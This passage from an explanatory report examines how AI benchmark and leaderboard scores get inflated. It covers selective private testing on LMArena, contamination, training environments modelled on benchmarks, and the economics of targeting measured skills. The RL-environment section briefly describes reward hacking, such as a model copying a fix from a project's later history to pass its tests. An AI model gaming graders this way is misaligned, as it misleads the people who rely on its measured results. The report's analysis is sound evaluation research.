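Singh and colleagues simulated a lab whose versions had an average rating of 1,200 and raised the number of versions from 0 to 50. In their summary, they estimate a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of about 50 points from 20 versions in their main text. By the arithmetic above, the 100-point gain requires a spread of about 65 points between the measured ratings, and the 50-point gain requires about 27. Both spreads are much wider than the noise in a rating based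 on 2,000 votes, so gains that large would have to come mostly from real differences between versions.

They also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to the live site without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy got a rating of 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance can easily produce a 17-point gap. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If the margins are 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time, so one version was probably better at winning votes.

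#### Unequal data

A lab that serves its own model on Arena sees every question the model gets, and it sees more questions if it has more versions on the site or if Arena selects its models more often. Google and OpenAI each had a model that took part in 34% of all battles on its busiest day, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

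This data could help a lab prepare, because some questions recur. Of the questions that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. But most questions were new, so the data probably helps a lab mainly by showing what kinds of questions visitors ask.

To measure the value of the data, the researchers trained a small Cohere model three times, with the same amount of training each time. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. The researchers then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors. GPT-4o judged the answers.

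| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while scores on MMLU, the large set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model do well on Arena questions, but MMLU is a weak test of whether the gains carry over, because it measures factual knowledge, which we wouldn't expect practice at conversation to improve. A better test would have used open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena.

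#### Removing models

Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found another 205 that it had almost stopped showing to visitors without saying so. Arena dropped 88% to 89% of open models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

Removing models can distort the ratings of those that remain. In one simulation, four models competed on two types of task, and the second type became more common halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the order of the final ranking, because its results came only from the earlier mix of tasks. In another simulation, seven models had too few opponents in common, and the ratings put four of them in the wrong order. These simulations don't measure how far off Arena's actual ranking was.

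### LMArena's reply

LMArena first replied on social media that it publishes a score only for the model a lab releases, so labs can't simply report the highest score from testing. Willison objected that a lab can release whichever version scored highest. LMArena's statement also didn't fit its own leaderboard, which had included a version of Maverick that Meta had not released that same month.

In a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed specific claims, beginning with the share of open models. Singh and colleagues had put it at 8.8%, but LMArena put it at 40.9% and said the lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. This dispute is largely about what counts as open and is unrelated to private testing.

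LMArena had a stronger case against the 100-point gain. It pointed out that the number came from a simulation and depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen. Its own analysis found that selection added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this effect would shrink to zero as new votes came in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes the noise is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

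But with scores spaced as they were in early 2026, 11 points would be worth about four places among the top 20 models. LMArena had also been announcing a pre-tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes cast before its release. The bias was therefore largest on launch day, when the score got the most attention.

LMArena also argued that any larger gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that helping labs find their best model is good. This is true if Arena votes are a good measure of quality. Maverick is a counterexample, since the version that did best with voters was one Meta had tuned for conversation and chose not to release as its standard model.

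The two sides hardly disagree about the identical copies of Aya Vision. LMArena said that the scores were within the margin of error, as we would expect from identical models. Singh and colleagues pointed out that noise had put four other models between the copies. LMArena answered that there was no evidence that the rankings would differ, which may have been true of its official ranks if models with overlapping margins could share a place. By early 2026, according to Hays and colleagues, Arena didn't allow ties.

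LMArena denied that it favoured large labs. It said that any provider could submit as many versions as it liked if Arena had capacity, and that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had counted four private versions from Cohere on the main leaderboard, all submitted for their own experiments, and said that Cohere had never used private testing before those experiments. So Cohere could get access once it knew to ask. The evidence doesn't show whether smaller labs knew they could ask, or whether Arena ever turned any away.

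In the related dispute over an "unstated policy," LMArena correctly replied that its rules for private testing had been public since March 2024. But it also promised in that reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that labs could test multiple variants, which implies that the existing rules didn't. A later copy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, includes such a statement.

LMArena was also right about the 112% gain, which came from 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues accepted this at least in their wording, changing "on the arena distribution" in their original abstract to specify ArenaHard in the NeurIPS abstract. They defend ArenaHard as a substitute because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation describes models that labs trained in many different ways, and it may be weaker for a model trained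 on Arena data.

LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often. It said that this improved the experience for visitors and that large labs had more of the best models. This explains the unequal sampling, but large labs still have an advantage in data.

### Submitting near-copies

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every version a lab tests, limit the number of private versions, and disclose how many each lab had tried. Publishing every score would stop labs from hiding bad results, but they would still gain from submitting many versions. Hays and colleagues at MIT show this gain in a model of a leaderboard with no private testing.

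In their model, each lab has a set of distinct AI models and decides how many copies of each to submit. Visitors vote exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, and every pair of models gets the same number of votes. A lab benefits only when one of its models comes first on a leaderboard it cares about, such as the ranking of all models or of open-weight models only, so a bad score for one copy does not hurt it.

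Adding a copy of a model gives the lab another chance at a lucky rating, because the copy gets its own votes. Hays and colleagues compare this to an extra lottery ticket. The copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which can help or hurt the lab. The researchers prove that if the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, and there are enough models and enough votes per pair, the first effect outweighs the second and the lab always does better by adding another copy.

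The gain can be large. If ten labs each submit one model and all ten are equally good, each lab has a 10% chance of coming first. If one lab submits five copies of its model instead of one, there are 14 models on the leaderboard and its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

They then ran simulations based on Arena's leaderboards as of 1 January 2026, treating the published ratings as the models' true quality. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, a single extra copy raised some models about eight places. Copies helped much less on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. Copies also did little for the very best and very worst models, which have fewer close competitors.

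#### Asking labs to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each lab submits its models along with its own ranking of them. Arena calculates ratings as usual, then lowers any model's rating to that of the lowest-rated model the lab ranked above it.

Suppose a lab submits two identical copies, X and Y, and ranks X above Y. If X gets 1,490 and Y gets 1,512, the rule lowers Y to 1,490. If X gets 1,512 and Y gets 1,490, both keep their ratings. Either way, the lab's best rating is whatever X got, just as if it had submitted X alone. The second copy doesn't help because the lab has to rank the copies before it knows which will be lucky. Arena doesn't need to detect copies, which would be hard without access to the models' internals.

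Adding copies can still help a lab slightly by changing the competition for everyone else, but Hays and colleagues prove that this gain shrinks as the number of votes grows. In their simulations, the average gain was close to zero, though a few models rose by up to about two places. If labs rank their models correctly, the rule never increases the largest error in the ratings. In the simulations, it made the rankings more accurate unless labs made very large mistakes in ranking their own models.

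The correction relies on labs' rankings of their own models, which labs can have reason to falsify. Suppose a lab has a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight one, and only the open-weight model has a chance of winning a leaderboard. If the lab ranks them honestly, an unluckily low score for the closed model could hurt the open-weight model, so the lab has a reason to rank the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard, which makes honest ranking the lab's best strategy but could show the same two models in a different order on different leaderboards. Another variant follows the lab's ranking only where the margins of error overlap, so that a mistaken ranking can't override clear evidence from votes.

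Their analysis also assumes that every model arrives at once, but labs on Arena submit models over time. A lab could submit a copy, see its score, then submit another and rank it above the last, repeating this until one got a lucky score. The rule also doesn't address what happened with Maverick, because a version tuned to please voters would keep its high rating if the lab ranked it first.

### Arena's present rules

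Arena still allows private testing, and its rules now state that labs can test several versions of a model, "subject to our system's constraints". The latest copy of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is undated but newer than the April 2026 version. Arena still adds each unreleased model under its own anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes, sends the lab the results privately, and removes the model. The lab can withdraw a model before then.

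If the lab later releases a version it has tested, Arena marks the score as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. In 2025, LMArena said it would use this mark only if a lab had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and would keep it until the model had 2,000 new votes. The rule now covers every tested model, but Arena no longer specifies how many new votes are enough.

Several rules deal with the Maverick problem. A lab that wants a score on the leaderboard before the model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score, and keep it available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. The April rules also let a lab choose a system prompt, or standing instructions for the model, when Arena tested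 a public model. The newer copy omits this permission, though Arena doesn't say that it now forbids the practice.

Arena has also responded to the complaint about silent removals by keeping a public list of retired models. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Arena still shows some models more often than others, but reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the ratings. It logs changes to its methods in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In October 2026, for example, it recorded that an AI judge would replace simple rules for detecting failed commands on its agent leaderboard.

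The rules don't require Arena or the lab to disclose how many versions the lab tested or how the unpublished ones scored. Singh and colleagues and Willison had asked for this disclosure. In its FAQ, Arena argues that AI companies test many variations privately anyway, and that Arena opens this testing to everyone. Visitors can try the unreleased models, but only the labs get the results.

At the minimum of 1,000 votes, the noise in a rating is about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would therefore be rated about 22 points too high on launch day. A model that the lab had tested only once would on average be rated correctly, but both would be marked "preliminary".

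## How a published score becomes a training target

A lab that tests several versions on Arena is choosing between models it has already trained. A published score can also affect a model earlier, by influencing which examples a lab trains it on and which problems its researchers work on. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that labs target what gets measured. He was referring to the many ordinary ways researchers can raise a score, not to training on the test set, and he warned that some of these methods won't help users.

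### Test questions in the training data

Test questions can end up in a language model's training material at either of two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the lab uses smaller sets of examples and exercises to teach it to answer questions and carry out tasks. A model that memorises the answers scores higher on the test but gets almost no better at other work.

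*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models with public training data. Between pretraining and post-training, the developers added a stage called midtraining, in which the model reads 100 billion tokens of selected text. They used a new method to remove evaluation questions from that text, and outsiders can check the result because the data is public. Outsiders have to take similar assurances about the leading commercial models on trust, because the makers don't publish their training data.

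A filter that looks for matching strings of words will miss a reworded question. "A train covers 180 kilometres in 90 minutes" and "180 kilometres took the train an hour and a half" give the same facts but have little wording in common. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) analysed Olmo 3's training data by meaning. It converted a 1% sample of the data from the earlier training stages, and all of three post-training sets, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. The paper concludes that overlap in meaning between training data and test questions makes benchmarks a test of shallow generalization.

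### Training tasks that resemble the test

A lab can remove every test question from its training data and still generate thousands like them. It has a language model write variations on the kind of problem a benchmark contains, with different numbers and settings, then checks the answers and trains on the results. At least 17% of Olmo 3's midtraining text is synthetic mathematics. Two of the datasets have names beginning with TinyMATH, which echoes MATH, a well-known benchmark of competition problems. The developers disclosed all of this, and mathematics is a reasonable subject to train a model on.

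This kind of practice is also fairly cheap. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) ("AI data companies are fierce"), an article on the Chinese data market, cites one training team as saying that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can bring a model to a high level in some specialist fields. Records of what users did in an application sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, so 10,000 of them would cost about $1.5 million to $4.4 million. A lab that buys 100,000 examples may rework them into 300,000.

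Branford and Kraft relay the suspicion that developers tailor their training examples to SWE-bench, and they compare the effect to memorisation. The comparison seems too strong as a general rule. A model trained on thousands of varied software faults has probably learned something about fixing software, even if developers chose the faults with a benchmark in mind. The more the practice tasks differ from one another and from the test, the more widely the gain should carry over.

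Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, is more pessimistic. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first, because labs collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. But a student who does very well after 100 hours is probably more talented, as Sutskever more or less conceded when he said this student has "it". The comparison therefore shows only that the extra 9,900 hours didn't produce that talent, not that they did any harm.

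### Environments built like benchmarks

Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The software in which the model acts is called an environment, and vendors usually sell it together with the tasks and graders. Barber and Denain, who interviewed or corresponded with 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a software project with a bug. The model gets the project and some tools, and the grader checks whether the project's tests pass.

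A programming benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified has the same parts, so the same software can test a model or train it. In his post *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave this as the main reason he lost trust in benchmarks that year. He argued that a lab can, almost by definition, train on a benchmark with reinforcement learning, either directly or through similar tasks that a model generates. He thought teams in the labs "inevitably" build environments close to the benchmarks.

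Sutskever described how this might happen without anyone intending to cheat. Labs pretrain on all the text they can get, but they have to choose what to use for reinforcement learning, and a team that wants good results on release day will ask which training tasks would help. He said that people "take inspiration from the evals" and that this was probably inadvertent. His claim that every company has a team producing environments was secondhand ("from what I hear"). Still, he and Karpathy both know how labs work, and they describe the same mechanism.

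The way models are trained makes it attractive to imitate benchmarks. A model learns nothing from comparing its attempts at a task if they all fail or all succeed. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said a lab might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A good benchmark already has clear graders and tasks of varied difficulty. One interviewee thought the best people to build environments were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

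The model also learns to exploit whatever the grader fails to check. Interviewees' top concern was reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. On a software task, for example, a model might look up the repair in the project's later history. A researcher at a newer lab pointed out that some honest solutions may also be better designed than others, but a grader that only runs the tests gives the same reward to all that pass. This training should therefore carry over well to repairs that have a clear test, and less well to programming that needs judgment.

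### The market for environments

Labs build some training environments themselves and buy others from start-ups and data vendors. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes a lab that wants its model to make better slides. A vendor builds a clone of PowerPoint and hires people such as management consultants and designers to write grading criteria. For programming tasks, vendors buy companies' code archives, which contain bugs and the engineers' fixes. Huxiu reports that one Chinese vendor, Humanlaya, looks for the emails, chats and business records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 staff at their peak. A vendor that obtains such records must then rebuild the connections between them in a simulated office where a model can practise.

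Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and rarely $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a close copy of a complex product like Slack costs about $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Labs pay four to five times more for exclusive use of an environment. The company Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task, so computing can cost more than the task itself.

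Nobody has published a reliable figure for the whole market in RL environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an undated analysis by an investment firm, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year and expects labs' total spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend perhaps a few hundred million dollars, not $1 billion. ChinaTalk writes that American companies sell Chinese labs roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this figure covers data work in general and that nobody has separated out environments.

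The largest vendors depend heavily on the labs. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document described by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). On 9 July it bought Deeptune, an environment builder (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor also publishes the APEX benchmark, so it now writes tests and sells practice environments for similar kinds of work. UniPat, a Chinese vendor, has published a test of 3,213 cases in medicine, finance and law, with about 22 marking criteria per question, and vendors use the same kind of marking scheme for training tasks.

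Some of this spending is clearly aimed at benchmarks. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, offers bounties for some that are based on prominent benchmarks, and Huxiu repeats unconfirmed reports of buying questions to climb rankings. But most of the orders that Barber and Denain heard about had an ordinary commercial purpose. Demand was growing fastest for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and one founder said that labs look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". A model that learns to file expense reports in a realistic copy of the software will probably get better at the real task. The size of the market is therefore evidence that labs train on work they can grade, but only weak evidence that they train toward particular tests.

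The market may also make models more alike. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese labs buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know these have already worked. An environment costs a vendor almost nothing to resell and loses value as models improve, so the vendor has a reason to sell it to everyone quickly. If several labs train on the same environment and an evaluator's test resembles it, their scores will rise together. The ranking would stay about the same, so the inflation would be harder to notice.

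### Testing too often on the same questions

A lab can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on anything like it. Each time researchers test a change and keep it because the score went up, they learn a little about that particular set of questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 sheets of random guesses. Each sheet scores about 50%, and about half score slightly more. The guesser keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. The combined sheet would score about 60%, or about 71% if the guesser had started with 1,000 random sheets. On new questions the guesser would still score about 50%.

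In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied overfitting by repeated testing in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions many times and see a score each time. Organisers had tried rough remedies such as rounding the scores or limiting how often people could submit. Blum and Hardt's algorithm shows an entrant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise leaves the old score up. If an entrant's first sheet of random guesses scores 50% and the margin is five points, another random sheet would beat that by enough only about once in 1,000 tries. The entrant would see 50% almost every time and couldn't tell which sheets to keep. Blum and Hardt proved that the algorithm keeps the leaderboard accurate and showed that it worked on real submissions to a Kaggle competition.

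An entrant with several accounts can get around part of this protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and halving the error takes about eight times as much data. A lab that tests ten unreleased models under ten anonymous names is in much the same position as an entrant with ten accounts.

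The Ladder only works when the organiser controls the answers. On a published benchmark, a lab can test its models on its own computers as often as it likes. During training it saves many checkpoints, copies of the model at different stages, and then has to pick one. Suppose 20 checkpoints of equal ability answer 400 of 500 questions identically and are right about half the time on the other 100, more or less at random. Their scores would typically vary by one percentage point, and the highest-scoring one would look almost two points better than it is.

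On Arena, new votes remove this kind of luck. On a fixed benchmark, rerunning the chosen checkpoint may not, because it happens to suit those questions and may answer them the same way every time. Only new questions would show how much of its lead was luck. If the checkpoints really differ in ability, part of the lead will carry over. A lab can limit the problem by choosing its checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

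It is hard to say how often labs choose checkpoints this way, since they have little reason to publish the details. Their choice of settings is better documented. OpenAI's Astra page gives the highest score from any reasoning effort.

### Tuning the harness and the effort

Developers can also raise an unchanged model's score by changing the harness or giving the model more time to reason. Some build the model and harness together. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), Cognition did this with its coding agent SWE-1.5. A model trained this way learns to work with the tools and memory it will have during the test.

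Customers see such gains only if they get the same harness. OpenAI's customers get the two memory settings that raised its models' scores on ARC-AGI-3, but hardly anyone would put 32 worked examples in front of each question, as Google did for MMLU. Higher reasoning effort helps only customers who are willing to pay for it and wait.

### What researchers choose to work on

A score can influence a lab's plans without any researcher looking at a test question. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of office tasks, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. According to Huxiu, OpenAI and Anthropic are moving through fields such as finance, law and science roughly in order of economic value. Huxiu also describes a team that divided its work on a model for text, images and sound into more than 20 basic abilities and 80 or 90 specialist uses. The researchers added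 data for each category, ran experiments, and checked which abilities had improved.

This is sensible management, and its gains should carry over best because the goal is the work itself. But a team that checks progress branch by branch will see little reward for work on a branch that has no good test. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) wrote, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." He argued that raising scores is expensive but that researchers have a much clearer method for it than for making meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If he's right, labs will lean on existing benchmarks, including ones they know are imperfect.

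### Dividing effort between two skills

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for jobs where an employer can measure only some of the work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) retells their example of a teacher. If a school ties pay to pupils' test scores, the teacher has a reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even if the test measures something worthwhile. The same reasoning suggests that a lab that concentrates on measured skills may let unmeasured ones get worse.

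*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) sets out the usual version of the model, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and bears the cost. The employer sees only a noisy signal of the effort on each task and pays according to the signals. Here the lab is the worker, buyers are the employer, and benchmark scores are the signals. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) has a variant closer to the AI market, where buyers don't sign contracts that pay a lab by its score. In that variant, the worker's reward depends on what the market expects of them.

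Suppose a lab has 100 researcher-months to spend on its next model. It can improve the model's ability to fix bugs, which a benchmark measures, or to write maintainable code, which no benchmark measures. Spending m months on a skill raises it by 10√m points, so the first 25 months add 50 points and the next 75 add only 50 more. Customers value a point of either skill equally.

The lab also wants a high composite score. The benchmark has a weight of w in the composite, and the lab values one composite point as much as ten points of skill. It therefore chooses m, the months spent on fixing faults, to make this sum as large as possible:

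(1 + 10w) × 10√m + 10√(100 − m)

The sum is largest when the lab spends (1 + 10w)² times as many months on fixing faults as on maintainable code. When the weight w is 10%, that is 4 times as many, or 80 months on fixing faults and 20 on maintainable code.

| Benchmark's weight in the composite | Months on fixing faults | Months on maintainable code | Gain in fixing faults | Gain in maintainable code | Total gain for customers |
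|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| 5% | 69 | 31 | 83 | 55 | 139 |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 89 | 45 | 134 |
| 20% | 90 | 10 | 95 | 32 | 126 |

At a weight of 20%, the measured gain is a third larger than it would be without the composite, but the total gain for customers is 11% smaller. Someone who saw only the benchmark would think the lab had done better. At 5%, the total gain for customers is only about 2% smaller. The tests in the Intelligence Index have weights of 5% to 15%, but the results depend equally on how much the lab cares about its rank. If one composite point were worth 20 points of skill to the lab, a weight of 5% would have the effect that 10% has in the table.

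The evaluator could restore the even split by adding an equally weighted test of maintainable code. This is the argument for broad composites, although no composite can cover everything customers want. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses the same kind of model to study how an evaluator should combine benchmark items.

The example assumes a favourable case for the lab, in which customers value both skills. Some effort raises a score without helping anyone, and *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* calls this "window dressing" as opposed to productive effort. Competition can encourage window dressing. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models machine-learning contests in which entrants divide their effort between creative work, which the organiser values, and mechanical work, which AI has made easy. In the model, entrants put too much effort into mechanical work because it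 raises the visible score. The researchers also used a language model to estimate both kinds of effort from code that people wrote for Kaggle competitions.

### When the skills improve together

Targeting a benchmark does much less harm if work on the measured skill also improves the unmeasured one. Economists call two tasks complements when effort on one makes effort on the other easier, and substitutes when it makes it harder. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives these definitions in its account of Holmström and Milgrom's work.

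Suppose in the example every month spent on one skill also counts as half a month on the other. Without a composite, the lab would again split its time evenly. Each skill would get the benefit of 75 months and gain 87 points, for a total of 173. With a weight of 10%, the lab would spend all 100 months on fixing faults. That skill would gain 100 points and maintainable code would gain 71, for a total of 171. Customers would lose only about 1%, even though the lab would do no work on maintainable code. If every month counted in full for both skills, they would lose nothing.

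So the harm depends mainly on how far training on one task improves others, which seems to vary by field. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't carry over as well to other abilities, which agrees with Hill-Smith's view of competition mathematics. Barber and Denain also write that training on code has already produced a demonstrated improvement. One researcher they interviewed wanted tasks that resemble each other and draw on common skills, and training on one such task would do no harm because it would improve the others.

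Labs have a commercial reason to find out which training carries over to other tasks. Huxiu reports that Chinese labs now run ablations on the data they buy, training with and without it to see what it adds, and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess. But an ablation shows only the effects that the lab measures. If the lab compares the two models on the benchmarks that buyers look at, data that helps only with those benchmarks will pass.

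## Evidence that models are optimised toward benchmarks

Outsiders have to judge from models' results whether labs optimised them for benchmarks. Such optimisation is easily confused with accidental contamination and with faulty tests, which reject good answers or accept bad ones. Contamination and faulty tests make scores misleading, but only deliberate targeting would show that published scores influence how labs train their models.

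### Benchmarks that labs cite and those they don't

If labs tune their models for the benchmarks in their announcements, the models should look stronger on those than on benchmarks that labs never mention. Ho and colleagues tested this with the statistical method behind Epoch AI's index. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) had publicly reported a score on it.

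The uncited benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They compared nine cited ones, including SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, with ten uncited ones, estimating each model's capability separately from each group. The two estimates would normally have different zero points, so the researchers put one benchmark in both groups to align the scales. They repeated the calculation with different shared benchmarks and averaged the results.

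The models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the cited benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues describe as a sixth of a year of progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that would raise a score of 50% to about 53%. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they divided the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each linking benchmark. The gap between the random groups was at least as large about 22% of the time on average, and between 10% and 37% of the time depending on the linking benchmark. They found no statistically significant evidence of labs optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores selectively.

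That is a fair description of the result, but the result is weak evidence that labs don't target benchmarks. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could miss a fairly large effect. A rough calculation from the reported p-values suggests that a gap had to be at least 0.2 units to be significant. A real advantage would have to be about 0.3 units, or half a year of progress, for the test to detect it four times out of five. Yet the ten best models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other. Targeting could therefore change the order of the top ten, and the test would probably miss it.

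The definition of the cited group also makes the comparison less precise. One citation by one lab puts a benchmark in the group for every model, including models from labs that never used it. Labs can also report a score without wanting it to be high. For example, a lab might run Cybench, a hacking test in the cited group, as a safety check. And a lab can train toward a benchmark without publishing its score, perhaps because the score was poor.

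The method can't detect inflation that is the same for every model. If labs' tuning raised every model by the equivalent of 0.3 units on SWE-bench Verified, the software would estimate that the benchmark was 0.3 units easier than it is, and its capability estimates would not change. The gap between the groups can only reflect targeting that helped some models more than others, such as newer models more than older ones.

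The test also doesn't detect targeting that improves a model generally. If a lab trains hard on software faults because of SWE-bench and the model also gets better at an uncited programming benchmark, scores on cited and uncited benchmarks rise together. Users would benefit, but a published score would still have influenced the lab's training. Ho and colleagues tested whether cited scores are inflated, so a null result doesn't show how much labs train toward cited benchmarks.

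A benchmark's publication date may be a better dividing line than a citation. Labs can't train toward a benchmark that doesn't exist yet, so researchers can check whether models released after it do better on it than their other scores would predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of this kind. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) hypothesises that older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster because developers repeatedly tune their models on them. But the same pattern could also appear if benchmarks become popular because models are making progress on them.

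### Familiar tasks and new ones

A more direct approach is to write new tasks like the public ones and see whether scores fall. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the inflation gap as a model's score on the public tasks minus its score on a matched, unreleased set. The two sets must be equally difficult, because even a model that was not optimised toward the benchmark would score lower on harder tasks.

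In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of the popular school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, and looked for models that did worse on it. Some families of models did, while most of the strongest models of the time did about as well on both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes another 2024 study, which made a twin of a public question-answering benchmark and required it to pass four statistical checks that it was indistinguishable from the original. Of the 20 models tested, some scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public version. The typical gap was smaller, and the result doesn't tell us how large the gap is for programming tasks.

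Programming comparisons are harder to interpret. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) compared scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses programming tasks from existing software projects, with scores on DeepSWE, a newly written benchmark. Leading models were within about 30 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro but were spread across 70 points on DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5 led with 70%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat took this as a sign that some mid-range models had been overperforming on easier and possibly contaminated tests.

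The simpler explanation is that DeepSWE is harder. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE's problems are more difficult to diagnose and need more code to solve. A student can answer 39% of the questions on an intermediate exam correctly without cheating and still fail every question on an advanced one. Datacurve, which wrote DeepSWE, also sells coding data to labs, so it stands to gain from a benchmark on which models do badly.

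A tighter comparison keeps the original tasks and changes a few details. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in October 2026 with MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. A modified task might require lowercase filenames. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with two models in the same harness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

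The researchers gave each model four attempts at every original task and two at every modified one. With that many attempts, chance would typically change the gap by about four points, so chance can't easily explain drops of 13 and 16 points. Qin and colleagues suggest that models may be overfitting to specific benchmarks.

The modifications could also have made the tasks harder, since an extra requirement gives a model another way to fail. Researchers could check this by testing models released before DeepSWE, which can't have trained on it. If those models also lost 13 to 16 points, the modified tasks would be harder. If they lost two or three, most of the newer models' drop would come from familiarity with the originals.

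If familiarity does explain the drop, DeepSWE lost its novelty quickly. In May it was the new benchmark used to show that scores on an old one were inflated, and by November Qin and colleagues were using it as the familiar benchmark.

Access to a benchmark's problems doesn't always raise a model's score. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5.2 Pro solved a larger share of the problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI than of those OpenAI could see, although the comparison covered only 48 problems.

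### Models that recite the test

A lower score on new tasks only suggests that a model was trained on the old ones. The evidence is much stronger if the model reproduces test material that was not in its prompt.

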